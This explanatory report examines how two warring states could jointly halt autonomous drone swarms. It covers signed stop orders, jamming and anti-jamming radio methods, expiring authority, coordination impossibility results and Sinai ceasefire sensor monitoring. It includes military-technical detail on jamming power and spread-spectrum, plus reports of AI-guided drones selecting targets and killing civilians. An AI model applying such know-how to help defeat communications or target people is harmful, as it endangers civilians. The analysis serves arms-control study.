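Many signature schemes use a fresh random number for each signature. A signer can hide ten bits by trying random numbers until ten agreed positions in the signature match those bits, which takes about 1,000 attempts. Simmons reported that by 1998 popular schemes could potentially hide a couple of hundred bits.

Details of the missile plan are uncertain, but the mathematics doesn't depend on them. ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports a reader's objection that Simmons may have confused the Minuteman with the later MX missile. It also reports his own view that the government dropped the plan because of its cost.

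Anderson's remedy is a scheme such as RSA, in which the signer has no random number to choose. Ed25519 calculates its number by a fixed rule, but an outsider can't tell whether the signer followed it. Hidden data in the stop order hardly matters, since both governments can already send secret orders through their own transmitters. It would matter if northern drones had to confirm their stop with signing equipment that South had supplied. South could then use ten hidden bits in each reply to identify which of 1,000 launchers it came from.

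### Sincerity and coercion

A signature proves that somebody used the private key on that exact message, but not that the person meant it. In the first official Soviet message on the hotline, in June 1967, Moscow said it wanted to end the war between Israel and Egypt and asked the Americans to work for the same. The link gave President Johnson good reason to believe that the message was genuine, but he still had to judge whether it was sincere. South could likewise sign a joint stop order and keep some drones that ignore it.

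An honest signer may also be mistaken. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. A signature on that report would have proved only that it came from the warning system.

The operators also might not find out about a deception. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) points out that a drone with poor communications might spare a marked target without its owners knowing. Even if they found out, they might struggle to establish whether the mark was justified. A drone could at least store every order it obeys, so its owners could check the signatures if it came home.

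Coercion is the hardest case, because a captured officer can be forced to produce a valid signature. Banks and alarm companies deal with this by giving staff a duress code, which appears to work normally but secretly calls for help. North could give its officers a duress key whose signatures South's drones would accept but North's would reject. This would protect North against a forced stand-down, but it would also let North stage a false one, because South's drones would stop while North's fought on. The two governments could agree to ban such keys, but then an order signed at gunpoint would stop both forces just as a voluntary one would.

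## How could the signal reach weapons that are jammed, silent or without a receiver?

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and one of them killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the drones carried video cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and that none of them was transmitting. Nobody could have recalled them once they were in the air, even with a validly signed order.

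Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes how the attack seems to have worked. Operators launched about six drones towards the station, 14 kilometres from the front line. Near the end of the flight, software on a small Nvidia computer chose a target, most likely the station's propane tanks. The drone missed, struck an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there.

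The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, and it is incomplete. Reporters photographed the computers in two wrecked drones, but Meduza notes that the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* treats the missing antennas and the computers together as a sign of autonomy. A missing antenna would prove little by itself, since a missile on a fixed course doesn't need an operator's link either. However the drone found its target, a radio message can't stop a weapon that has no receiver.

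Ukraine has used similar weapons. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack two years earlier in which ten autonomous drones hit a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers.

Since a drone can listen without transmitting, North and South could agree to put a receive-only radio in every drone. Only a mechanism built in by its owner before launch can stop a drone that has no receiver.

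A stand-down signal could reach a fibre-optic drone through the cable that connects it to its operator, which jammers can't block. The signal could go to the operator's ground station, which could pass it along the cable automatically. If the cable snaps, the signal can no longer reach the drone.

### The submarines of May 1945

Seawater blocks most radio, so a submerged submarine can miss an order that everyone else receives. At 3:14 p.m. on 4 May 1945, Admiral Dönitz, Germany's head of state after Hitler's death, ordered all German submarines to cease hostilities and return to base. Forty-five were in the Atlantic. Many did not receive the message and some crews disregarded it, according to the official British naval history (quoted in Hoheisel and Huxmann, 2000).

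The next day U-853 torpedoed the American coal ship Black Point off Rhode Island, killing 12 of the 46 crew, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 047*. American forces then sank U-853, killing everyone aboard, so its captain never explained whether he had received the order. The same history says that another submarine, U-881, probably had not received the order when American forces sank it on 6 May, also killing everyone aboard.

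On 7 May U-2336 sank two merchant ships, the Avondale Park and the Sneland, off Scotland. *Emil Klusmeier*, a biography of its commander, records that he had left on patrol on 1 May, before the order went out, and that he surrendered at Kiel on 14 May.

All this happened with a recall that the crews' own admiral sent over a radio system built for them. A mutual signal would have to be more reliable, even though it would pass between enemies. The crew of a torpedoed ship can't tell whether the submarine missed the order or ignored it. An underwater drone could come up to listen at fixed times, but a ceasefire at sea would then have to allow for the hours when the drone can't hear the signal.

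### A 10-watt jammer against a 1,000-watt transmitter

Over the strait the drones would be in the air, where radio travels well, and the obstacle would be jamming. Suppose North broadcasts the stop order with 1,000 watts from 100 kilometres away. A southern jammer 5 kilometres from the drone is transmitting 10 watts. Radio power weakens with the square of the distance, so in the same arbitrary units the drone receives:

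order: 1,000 ÷ 100² = 0.1

jammer: 10 ÷ 5² = 0.4

The jammer's signal is four times as strong as North's at the drone, although the jammer transmits with a hundredth of the power. North would need 4,000 watts to match it, or 100,000 watts if the jammer moved to within 1 kilometre of the drone. These figures assume similar antennas, the same frequencies and a clear line to the drone. The last assumption favours North, because the curve of the Earth blocks the signal from a 100-metre mast to any drone 100 kilometres away that flies below about 200 metres.

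Spread spectrum can let the order get through stronger jamming. In direct-sequence spread spectrum, the sender multiplies each bit by a rapid code of plus and minus ones. The receiver multiplies the incoming signal by the same code and adds up the results. With a code of 100 steps, the order contributes 1 at each step, for a total of 100. A jammer with four times the order's power has twice its amplitude, but its noise doesn't match the code, so it mostly cancels out, leaving a total of about 20. Power is the square of amplitude, so the order now has 25 times the jamming's power.

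A 100-step code improves the ratio a hundredfold, which engineers call a gain of 20 decibels. Typical systems have gains of 20 to 60 decibels, or a factor of 100 to a million, according to *Jamming-resistant Broadcast Communication without Shared Keys* by Pöpper, Strasser and Čapkun. A higher gain requires more bandwidth. To send 100 bits a second with a gain of 30 decibels, the radio has to transmit 100,000 steps a second.

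The other common version is frequency hopping, in which sender and receiver jump between channels in the same secret order. A jammer that doesn't know the order has to guess the next channel or spread its power thinly over all of them.

### Why enemies can't share the code

Both versions fail if whoever is jamming knows the secret, because they can then use the same code or follow the same hops. For one broadcast to reach both forces, 2,000 drones would have to hold the code, and South could extract it from its own drones. Pöpper and colleagues point out that in any broadcast to receivers the sender doesn't trust, a dishonest receiver could use the shared key to jam the others. A digital signature doesn't help, because a drone can't use it to pick the order out of the noise.

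The simplest solution to this is for the two governments to sign the order together over a hotline, then each send it to its own drones using its own secret code. This requires a working command post on each side, and either government could withhold the order from its own force. Each might also struggle to confirm that the other had sent it.

A single broadcast to both sides would need to resist jamming without a shared secret. The sender and receiver can't agree on a code once jamming has started, because the messages they use to agree on it would be jammed too. *RIS-Jamming* (2023) describes this as a circular dependency. In 2008 Mario Strasser and colleagues at ETH Zurich proposed uncoordinated frequency hopping as a solution. The sender and receiver each hop between channels at random and occasionally land on the same one. The jammer can't predict which channel that will be, because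 the sender and receiver don't know in advance either.

Slides by Srdjan Capkun, who worked on the method, give an example with 200 channels and 1,600 hops a second, in which the two radios should meet about eight times a second. The message is 2,176 bits long, more than twice the length of the stop order with a compact signature. The sender cuts it into 13 pieces, each carrying a fingerprint of the next so that the receiver can discard false pieces inserted by an attacker. Because many meetings repeat a piece the receiver already has, collecting all 13 takes about 41 meetings, or five seconds. If a jammer blocks nine channels in ten at any moment, collecting them takes about 52 seconds.

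Pöpper and colleagues designed a related method for broadcasts. The sender picks a spreading code at random from a public list, and receivers record the signal and try the codes on the list until one fits. A jammer has to find the right code before the transmission ends, whereas a receiver can search its recording afterwards. In their example, a government warns the public of an attack, and every receiver holds the government's public key but shares no secret with it. A mutual stand-down would need a very similar arrangement. They calculated that reaching ten receivers under heavy jamming would take less than 30 seconds on average, in which time a drone in the strait flies about 1.7 kilometres. On their prototype, a software-defined radio, a typical message took well under 20 seconds with a gain of 21 decibels. That gain would be enough to beat the jammer in the example above.

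Pecina, Mohammadi and Pöpper (2017), in *Zero-Communication Seed Establishment for Anti-Jamming Techniques*, say that uncoordinated methods carry little data and cause significant delay under jamming. Capkun's slides put the delay of existing implementations at 0.2 to 300 seconds, and five minutes is a long time in a battle between drones. *Frequency hopping does not increase anti-jamming resilience of wireless channels* (2015) argues mathematically that if no single channel can get data past the jammer without a shared secret, hopping between channels can't either. On that analysis, hopping raises the data rate where some communication was already possible, but it doesn't restore a link that a jammer has completely overwhelmed.

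### Other ways in

The two states could also send the order by several routes, since a jammer built for one may not affect another.

| Route | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Reaches low-flying drones that are over the horizon from any mast | The signal is faint, so a nearby jammer drowns it easily |
| HF (3 to 30 megahertz) | Bounces off the upper atmosphere and can cross an ocean | Reception changes with the hour and the Sun, and efficient antennas are metres long |
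| VLF (3 to 30 kilohertz) | Reaches submarines some metres below the surface, and is hard to jam over a wide area | Needs an enormous transmitter and carries a few hundred bits a second at most |
| Relay drones | A weak transmitter is enough at close range | The relay reveals its position and may be shot down |
| Flashing light | Radio jamming has no effect on it | Needs a clear view, and fog or smoke blocks it |
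| Underwater sound | Reaches submerged vehicles that radio cannot | Slow, with a delay of 67 seconds over 100 kilometres |

A satellite link also depends on the satellite operator. Hindustan Times reports that Russian troops relied more on mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals, after SpaceX cut off their unauthorised Starlink terminals in February.

Relays look promising for the strait because received power falls with the square of distance. A relay drone with a 10-watt transmitter 2 kilometres from the jammed drone would deliver 10 ÷ 2² = 2.5 units of power, about six times as much as the jammer. Every drone that received the order could then pass it on. *Jamming Attacks and Anti-Jamming Strategies in Wireless Networks* (2021), a survey, describes a similar scheme for ordinary networks. The sender broadcasts on all channels and devices that have the message forward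 it to the rest. In experiments, this significantly improved resistance to jamming. The drones would have to break radio silence to relay the order, so a drone that obeyed it would also reveal its position to the enemy.

Light is the only signal that might reach drones like those in Zaporizhzhia, which had cameras but no antennas for an operator. Their software could in principle be trained to recognise a coded flash. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second can read about 15 flashes a second, so the 104-byte signed order would take 55 seconds. The lamp would have to stay in view throughout, while a drone in the strait would fly 3 kilometres. No such receiver is known to exist, and the drone's owner would have to agree to install it.

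### Is it enough to repeat the message?

Repeating the signal takes little effort and, in theory, works very well. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of reaching a given drone. The chance that a drone misses ten attempts in a row is 0.7^10, or 2.8%, so about 28 of North's 1,000 drones would miss the signal entirely. After twenty attempts, the average would be fewer than one.

But this holds only if the attempts are independent, and under jamming they aren't. A drone that missed the first attempt because it was next to a jammer is still next to the jammer a few seconds later. In the extreme case, the order always reaches the 300 drones in clear air and never reaches the 700 near the jammers. The average chance of success is still 30% per attempt, but repeating the order doesn't reach any more drones.

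Real jamming would fall somewhere between the two. Drones move, antennas turn, and a jammer may run out of power or be shot at, so spreading the attempts over several minutes helps. Changing the route helps more. Relay drones that could reach half of the 700 would do more good than any number of repeats from the original transmitter. But some failures would block every route, such as a software fault that makes all the drones reject the order.

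Even the 28 drones in the optimistic case could do a lot of damage, because they would be attacking southern drones that had already stopped.

### When silence means stop

Drones that can't receive a signal will still stop attacking if their permission to attack expires. Suppose each permission lasts ten minutes unless the commander renews it. When the two governments want to stop, they broadcast the order and also stop sending renewals. The drones that receive the order stop immediately, and the others stop when their permission expires.

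Ten minutes is still a long time for something that flies.

| Time limit | Distance at 30 metres a second | Distance at 200 kilometres an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.8 km | 3.3 km |
| 10 minutes | 18 km | 33 km |
| 1 hour | 108 km | 200 km |

With a ten-minute limit, a slow drone flying at 30 metres a second could cover 18 kilometres after its last renewal, and the drones in the strait could get a third of the way across. The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was 14 kilometres from the front, a distance the slow drone would cover in less than eight minutes. If the operators launched from close behind the line, the drone would have exploded before the limit ran out.

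A shorter limit makes the drone more likely to stop by accident. Suppose the commander sends a renewal every minute and each has a 30% chance of arriving. If the failures are independent, about 28 of 1,000 drones will miss ten in a row and stop while their commander still wants them to fight. If jammers instead block 700 of the drones completely, all 700 will stop.

The main objection to expiring authority is that jamming the renewals has the same effect as a stop order, so South could halt most of North's drones without forging anything. A state that expected this would set the limit at several hours, which would do little for a ceasefire. It could reduce the problem by letting drones with expired authority defend themselves but not look for new targets. It could also send the renewals through nearby relays, which are harder to jam.

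Armies are building autonomy into drones largely so that attacks can continue when the radio link fails. On both sides in Ukraine, software routinely takes over in the last seconds of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target, and stays locked on the target when jamming cuts the link. In January, Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling more than 200 drones, with software said to let them plan their own routes when jammed. Hindustan Times notes that nobody has independently verified the claim.

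Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that once a drone is jammed, only what people entered before launch still counts toward legal responsibility. An expiry time would be one of those entries, and it would at least show how long the commander had meant the drone to keep attacking by itself.

### The precedent of mines

States have already accepted time limits for one kind of weapon that nobody can recall, anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. Amended Protocol II (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires at least 90% of activated mines to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, typically when a battery runs flat, so that no more than one mine in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

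If an army scatters 1,000 of these mines, at most 100 may be left after a month and at most one after four months. The second limit is strict because the two mechanisms are different. If they fail independently, the backup may fail in only one of the remaining 100 mines. The same fault is unlikely to stop both a timer from firing and a battery from running down, whereas the same jamming would block a radio message even if it were sent ten times.

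The Protocol requires such mechanisms in scattered anti-vehicle mines only as far as feasible. It also let states postpone full compliance for older anti-personnel mines by up to nine years after it took effect.

An older rule is closer to expiring authority. One of the Hague conventions of 1907 forbids unanchored contact mines at sea unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. A drone's authority would similarly run out a set time after its last renewal.

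A drone's time limit would have to be far shorter than a mine's, since 30 days is more than 4,000 times as long as ten minutes. A drone that shuts down in flight also falls on whatever is below it, whereas a deactivated mine stays where it is, so a drone over a city would need somewhere safe to go before it shut down.

The states could copy the timer on a scattered mine, which takes no renewals and so gives an enemy no signal to jam. North could give each drone a fixed time to attack, just long enough for its mission, with no way to extend it. South could not shorten that time with a jammer. But if the drone had no receiver, neither government could shorten it for an earlier ceasefire.

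## Can two enemies be certain of stopping at the same moment?

Suppose each headquarters can reach all its own drones, and only the link between the two headquarters is unreliable. Both governments want to stop, but each will do so only if it is certain the other will too. If any message between them might be lost, no exchange of messages can give them that certainty.

### Two generals and a messenger

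In the coordinated attack problem, which *Common knowledge revisited* credits to the computer scientist Jim Gray, two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops above a valley where the enemy is waiting. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. Their generals have made no plan, and they can communicate only through a messenger, who might get lost in the dark or be captured.

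General A sends a note proposing an attack at dawn. He won't attack until he knows that the note arrived, so General B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and he knows that A won't attack without it, so he needs an acknowledgement of his acknowledgement, and so on. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes a version in which the messenger gets through every time and the generals still never attack.

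A stand-down has the same structure. If North proposes to stop at 14:00, it needs confirmation that South received the proposal, and South needs confirmation that North received the reply.

No finite number of messages can guarantee that both sides stop together. Suppose five were enough. The sender of the fifth can't tell whether it arrives, so he must stop either way. Since the two sides always stop together, the receiver must also stop whether or not it arrives. The fifth message therefore makes no difference, and four would have been enough. The same argument removes the fourth message, then the third, until none is left. But with no messages, South doesn't even know that North wants to stop.

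### What Halpern and Moses assumed

Halpern and Moses set out the conditions under which this holds. Each side follows fixed rules and decides what to do using only its own clock and the messages it has sent and received. Messages may stop arriving at any point, and a side that hears nothing cannot rule out that none of its own messages got through. If no message arrives, neither side stands down. The rules must also guarantee that one side never stands down without the other.

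The problem remains even if both sides have accurate clocks and don't have to stop at the same instant. Halpern and Moses proved that under these conditions no rules can even guarantee that the second side will eventually act.

To be certain of stopping together, two sides need common knowledge that both are stopping: each must know it, know that the other knows it, and so on without end. Each message that arrives adds at most one level of this knowledge. After North's first message, South knows that North wants to stop. After South's reply, North knows that South knows. Common knowledge needs infinitely many levels, so no finite number of messages can produce it.

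An open announcement can supply all those levels at once, as a puzzle about muddy children shows. Two children each have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's mud but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know, and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. A child who saw a clean forehead would have said yes, so each now realises that the other sees mud. When the father asks again, both say yes. If he had told each child privately, neither could have worked it out.

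Messages sent over an unreliable link cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without them. But if both sides can see the same clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. North and South could therefore agree in peacetime that all their drones will pause every quarter of an hour, and no jammer could prevent the pause by blocking messages. They would have to wait up to 15 minutes for the next pause, and seven and a half on average, and an enemy who meant to cheat would know exactly when to strike. Expiring authority is less reliable for this purpose because each government renews it separately, so one force may stop while the other still has permission to attack.

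### Ten copies

Real commanders might accept a very small risk instead of certainty. Halpern and Moses note that, given suitable assumptions about how often messages arrive, it is easy to write rules under which, if one side acts, the other very probably will too.

Suppose North sends ten copies of the order and then stops at the agreed time, whatever it hears. South stops if it receives at least one copy, so North stops alone only if all ten are lost. If each copy has a 30% chance of getting lost, independently of the others, the chance of that is 0.3^10, or about six in a million.

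Acknowledgements can't protect both sides. If North instead waits for one before stopping, the risk moves to South. South receives the order, sends ten acknowledgements and stops, but there is again a chance of about six in a million that none arrives and North fights on.

Jamming can make all ten copies fail together, just as it can when a force repeats an order to its own drones. A 1% chance of that raises the risk of North stopping alone to slightly over 1%, about 1,700 times as high.

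### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that players who merely weigh the risks can also fail to act together. Each of two players chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The risky action succeeds only if circumstances favour it and both players choose it, and a player who takes it alone loses more than he could have gained. The chance of favourable circumstances is less than half, and only the first player learns whether they hold. If they do, his computer sends a message to the second player's computer, which confirms it automatically. The computers keep confirming each other's confirmations until a message gets lost. Each player then sees how many messages his own computer has sent and chooses an action.

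Over the strait, standing down is the risky action, but it can benefit both sides if the first shot was an accident. Suppose each side gains 1 if both stop after an accident, a side that stops alone loses 2, and one message in ten is lost. If South receives nothing, it will assume the attack is real and keep fighting.

Now suppose that North knows the shot was an accident and has sent its message, but has received no confirmation. Either the message was lost, which has a 10% chance, or it arrived and the confirmation was lost, which has a 9% chance. So there is a 10/19, or 53%, chance that South has heard nothing and is still fighting. Even if South would stop on receiving the message, North would lose 0.58 on average by stopping (10/19 × 2 − 9/19 × 1), so it keeps fighting.

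If South has received and confirmed the message but heard nothing more, there is again a 53% chance that its confirmation was lost, in which case North is still fighting. South therefore keeps fighting too. The same reasoning applies to every further confirmation, so neither side stops, however many arrive.

Rubinstein presented this as a paradox, and it depends heavily on the automatic confirmations. *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game* (Binmore and Samuelson, 2001) studies a version in which players choose whether to send messages, and each message lowers the sender's payoff. In one stable outcome, the informed player sends a single message and both players act on it. With the numbers above, North would send one message and stop without waiting for a reply. South would stop when it received the message, knowing that North was stopping. North would gain 0.7 on average (0.9 ×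 1 − 0.1 × 2).

In practice, weapons should act on the first valid order, and neither side's decision should depend on a chain of confirmations. However, the two states would have to agree on this beforehand, because Binmore and Samuelson found another stable outcome in which the players ignore messages. The later study *Faulty Communication* found that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds with more realistic timing and may hold when players can choose whether to communicate.

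### Who stops last?

Both generals want the attack to succeed, so neither has a reason to deceive the other, but the commanders in the strait may have one. Drones that keep attacking for 30 seconds after the enemy's have stopped will meet much less resistance, so a commander who sincerely wants a ceasefire might still prefer to stop last.

Cryptographers study a similar problem called fair exchange, in which two parties who distrust each other swap electronic items, such as signatures on a contract. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, in *Fair Exchange*, set three requirements. Honest parties who both want the exchange must complete it, an honest party must not have to wait forever, and no honest party may lose anything valuable if the other cheats. The parties can't swap at the same instant, because sending an item takes time and either party can break off partway. If there is no limit on how long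 a message may take, an honest party can't tell a cheat from a slow network.

*A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts* (Even, Goldreich and Lempel, 1985) describes an earlier result by Even and Yacobi. It applies to protocols in which a single transmission takes the receiver from being unable to work out even one bit of the other party's signature to having all of it. One party must get a complete signature first, and he can then stop before the other gets his. Such a protocol can't guarantee both that honest parties get each other's signatures and that a cheat never gets a signature without giving his own.

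In 1999 Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner linked fair exchange to consensus, the problem of getting several computers to agree on a value when one may fail. No fixed procedure can guarantee consensus when messages may take any length of time, and they argued that the same limit applies to fair exchange without a trusted third party. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that even when delays are limited, the parties still need someone they all trust from the start. Dalton, Thomas and Cheung (2023), in *Two Party Fair Exchange*, dispute the need for a third party, but their paper is a preprint.

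The problem would appear in the strait as soon as the two governments tried to sign a joint order. Suppose North signs first and sends its signature to South. Only South can now complete the order, and it can choose when. If the order remains valid until 20:00, South could launch one more strike and issue the order once the strike has landed. If the order instead expired 20 seconds after North signed, South would have little time to exploit this, but also little time to reply honestly.

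Stopping a war differs from signing a contract in two ways. A drone that has stopped can usually start again, unlike a signature, which can't be taken back, so a side that cheats gains only until the other side notices and responds. But the cheated side can't turn to a court, as the victim of a broken contract can, because no court could force South's drones to stop in time.

### A start time set well ahead

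Even when every message is certain to arrive, an uncertain delay can prevent common knowledge. Suppose each message takes either no time or exactly ten seconds, and North sends an order without a timestamp. North has to wait ten seconds to be sure that South has it. South doesn't know which delay occurred, so it has to wait ten seconds after receiving the order to be sure that North knows it arrived. Each further round of "North knows that South knows" takes another ten seconds, and common knowledge would require infinitely many rounds.

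Halpern and Moses show that a time written in the message largely solves this. The start time has to be at least:

sending time + longest possible delay + largest difference between the clocks

If messages take at most 60 seconds and the clocks differ by at most two seconds, an order sent at 14:00:00 can set the stop for 14:01:02. Both sides will have the order by then, and they will stop within two seconds of each other. This does not give them common knowledge in the strict sense, but a drone flies only about 110 metres in two seconds.

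The drones keep fighting until the ceasefire starts, and in those 62 seconds each can fly 3.4 kilometres. Jamming removes any guaranteed limit on the delay. The states could allow five minutes and send more copies of the message by more routes, but the drones could then fly nearly 17 kilometres. A published deadline also gives both sides a reason to make last strikes before it. A ceasefire set well ahead could stop a skirmish between two patrols from spreading, but it would come too late to stop the skirmish itself.

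### Ten stages

The two forces could also stop in stages. Each side would stand down 100 of its 1,000 drones, check that the other had done the same, and then move on to the next 100. If South cheated at any stage, it would have only 100 more active drones than North.

Even and colleagues use a similar idea for signatures. Their protocol releases secrets bit by bit, so that at each stage both parties would need roughly the same amount of computing to work out the rest. A party who breaks off late might leave the other with twice as much computing to do, but never with nothing. This assumes the two have similar computing power, just as equal stages in the strait assume that 100 northern drones are worth about as much as 100 southern ones.

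South's advantage stays at 100 drones, but it matters more as the forces shrink.

| Stage at which South cheats | Northern drones still active | Southern drones still active | South's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 1,000 | 11% |
| 5 | 500 | 600 | 20% |
| 9 | 100 | 200 | 100% |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | North has nothing left in action |

The states could make the stages smaller towards the end. If each side stood down a tenth of its remaining drones at each stage, a side that cheated would never gain more than about an 11% advantage. But after ten stages each side would still have about 350 active drones, so at some point both would have to take the larger risk of stopping the rest.

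Standing down in stages is also slow. If each of ten stages takes 30 seconds, including the check, the whole process takes five minutes, and the drones' combined fighting time is five and a half times what it would be if they had all stopped after the first 30 seconds. If each check takes two minutes, which is optimistic over open water, the ten stages take at least 20 minutes.

### Separation before silence

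The drones could turn away from each other before they stop. While they withdraw, they may shoot back if attacked, but they may not pursue. Once they are far enough apart, they give up the right to shoot as well.

Two patrols 2 kilometres apart that fly away from each other at 200 kilometres an hour will be 10 kilometres apart after 72 seconds, ignoring the time they need to turn. A drone that then turned back would need three minutes to reach an opponent circling at that distance, and it could never catch one still flying home at the same speed. A missile flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour would cover the gap in 36 seconds, so the distance would have to be based on the fastest weapon either side has.

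Separating the forces reduces the loss from stopping alone. That weakens Rubinstein's argument, which assumes that the loss from acting alone exceeds the gain from acting together. If distance cut North's loss from 2 to 0.5, North would gain 0.21 on average by stopping even without a confirmation (0.47 × 1 − 0.53 × 0.5), provided South stops whenever it receives the message.

The drawback is that armed drones remain in the air for more than a minute, each entitled to return fire. A drone that turns away first may also expose itself to attack by one that hasn't yet received the order.

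### A neutral broadcaster

A trusted third party can solve the problem of who signs first. North and South would each send a signed consent to a neutral state, which would broadcast the stop order only after receiving both. South could no longer keep North's signature in reserve while launching another strike.

According to *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026), such a party must in theory have no interest except completing the exchange, and enough power over the participants to enforce it. A neutral state might meet the first condition and could make the signing fair. But it could hardly force 1,000 drones to obey, so the ceasefire itself could still be unfair.

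Many contract-signing protocols are more efficient because they call on the third party only when something goes wrong. This works better for purchases than for ceasefires, because South's extra strike might already have landed by the time North complained. Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues also proved in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* that in any fair and timely protocol of this kind, a party that prefers to wait for the other gives its opponent an advantage.

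An open broadcast can also reduce the chance that only one side stops, because both sides may hear it or miss it together. If each headquarters has a 10% chance of missing the broadcast and the failures are independent, there is an 18% chance that exactly one side hears it and stops alone. If the two sides always hear it or miss it together, that chance is zero. Coles and Shorrer, in *Correlation in the Multiplayer Electronic Mail Game*, found that players may be able to coordinate when the arrivals of their messages are sufficiently correlated. Correlated failures would therefore help here, although they make sending ten copies to one side less reliable. A jammer close to one headquarters could still block the broadcast for that side alone.

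The broadcast could take only seconds, but getting two governments to consent would take much longer. They could save that time by leaving signed consents with the neutral state in peacetime and letting it decide when a flash war had begun, but few governments would readily let another state make that decision.

A compromise would be to give each government a short time to object. Even and colleagues describe a "cancellation center" for contracts, where a signed contract becomes binding only if neither party cancels it within an agreed period. If the neutral state allowed 30 seconds for objections before the order took effect, each drone could fly 1.7 kilometres in that time. But a government whose objection was jammed would seem to have agreed. A government that ignored the final order could also blame jamming, and its enemy couldn't tell from the silence whether that was true.

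## What have sensors achieved in monitoring past ceasefires?

A government that has stopped its own drones will want to check for itself that the enemy's have stopped too. Nobody is known to have monitored a ceasefire between autonomous forces, but observers have used sensors to monitor ceasefires between armies since the 1970s. Two missions relied heavily on sensors, one in Egypt's Sinai desert from 1976 to 1980 and one in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2022. The Sinai ceasefire held, and monitors reported 90 violations in four years. In Ukraine the fighting continued, and monitors recorded more than 50,000 violations in three months of 2019.

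### Two passes in the Sinai

Armies have long used the Giddi and Mitla passes to cross the highlands of the Sinai Peninsula. Israel held both passes after its war with Egypt in October 1973. Under the Sinai II agreement, signed on 4 September 1975, Israel withdrew to the eastern end of the passes. A UN force of more than 4,000 troops patrolled a buffer zone between the two armies, and each side limited its forces next to the zone.

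Israel would not rely on the UN alone, because UN observers had left the Sinai at Egypt's request in 1967, just before that year's war. It asked for Americans to watch the passes, and Egypt agreed. Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State who brokered the agreement, said the United States was "not particularly anxious to play this role", according to the CIA's official history, *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission*.

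The US Sinai Field Mission began work on 22 February 1976. Its civilian staff had to detect movement into the passes and report it to Egypt, Israel and the UN at the same time, but they had no enforcement powers. They also inspected two surveillance stations, one Israeli and one Egyptian, that the agreement allowed inside the buffer zone.

The mission watched about 620 square kilometres. It placed a field of sensors at each end of each pass and built three watch stations overlooking all the fields except the one at the western end of the Giddi Pass. US forces had already used most of these sensors in Southeast Asia. The ranges below come from the official history and from Vannoni and Duggan's Sandia National Laboratories paper, *The role of unattended ground sensors (UGS) in regional confidence building*.

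| Sensor | What set it off | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Strain cable | Weight pressing on a buried cable | Up to several hundred metres of cable |
| Seismic | Vibration in the ground | A vehicle at 500 metres, a person at 50 |
| Acoustic | Sound, once the seismic sensor had picked up vibration | A vehicle at 100 metres, a person at 30 |
| Infrared | Something passing in front of it | A strip of road 3 to 7 metres wide |

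The official history describes the infrared sensor as a passive device that detected differences in temperature, whereas Vannoni and Duggan describe it as a pair of beams that a passing object interrupted. In both accounts, it showed which direction an object was moving. Vannoni and Duggan also list a magnetic sensor that could detect a truck at 15 to 20 metres and a man with a rifle at 3 or 4 metres.

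Using several kinds of sensor together helped identify false alarms. For example, an earth tremor could set off a seismic sensor, but the acoustic sensor beside it would transmit no engine noise.

### How people checked an alarm

If a truck drove into the Mitla Pass without permission, the sensors it passed sent radio signals to the nearest watch station, where a recorder marked them on a strip of paper. Each sensor field contained lines of sensors several kilometres long, so the operator could work out the truck's position, direction and speed from the order and timing of the marks. The operator could also estimate its weight and judge whether it was alone.

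The operator then had to find out whose truck it was. The two people on duty could identify a vehicle up to 20 kilometres away by day with binoculars and a telescope, and up to about 5 kilometres away at night with an image intensifier. UN checkpoints also told the mission's operations centre about every authorised convoy entering the buffer zone, so the operators had a list to check the truck against. If they still couldn't identify it, a UN patrol drove out to intercept it.

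Once the mission had confirmed a violation, it sent a written report by teletype to Egypt, Israel and the UN. The report could arrive within five minutes of the event. The Americans had planned to send these reports only to the two surveillance stations and the UN force, but Egypt and Israel insisted on direct lines to their defence ministries.

The sensors detected about 200 vehicles or other objects on a typical day, almost all of them authorised or harmless. They were also set off by earth tremors, sonic booms, artillery practice outside the zone, jogging UN soldiers and the camels of Sinai Bedouin. At that rate, the mission handled about 286,000 detections in four years, or about 3,200 for every violation it reported.

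Reporting depended heavily on human checks. At the western end of the Giddi Pass, the only sensor field without a watch station, reports were slower and less accurate than elsewhere until 1978, when the mission installed a remotely controlled television camera there. Fog and dust remained a problem everywhere. According to the official history, an infrared camera that could see through them performed well but needed too much maintenance. Vannoni and Duggan say the mission removed it because it was unreliable.

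### Ninety violations in four years

By 24 January 1980 the mission had reported 90 violations. It attributed 67 to Israel and two, both involving prohibited weapons, to Egypt. Those responsible for the other 21 were unknown; these were 19 flights by unidentified aircraft and two intrusions by people on foot or otherwise unauthorised.

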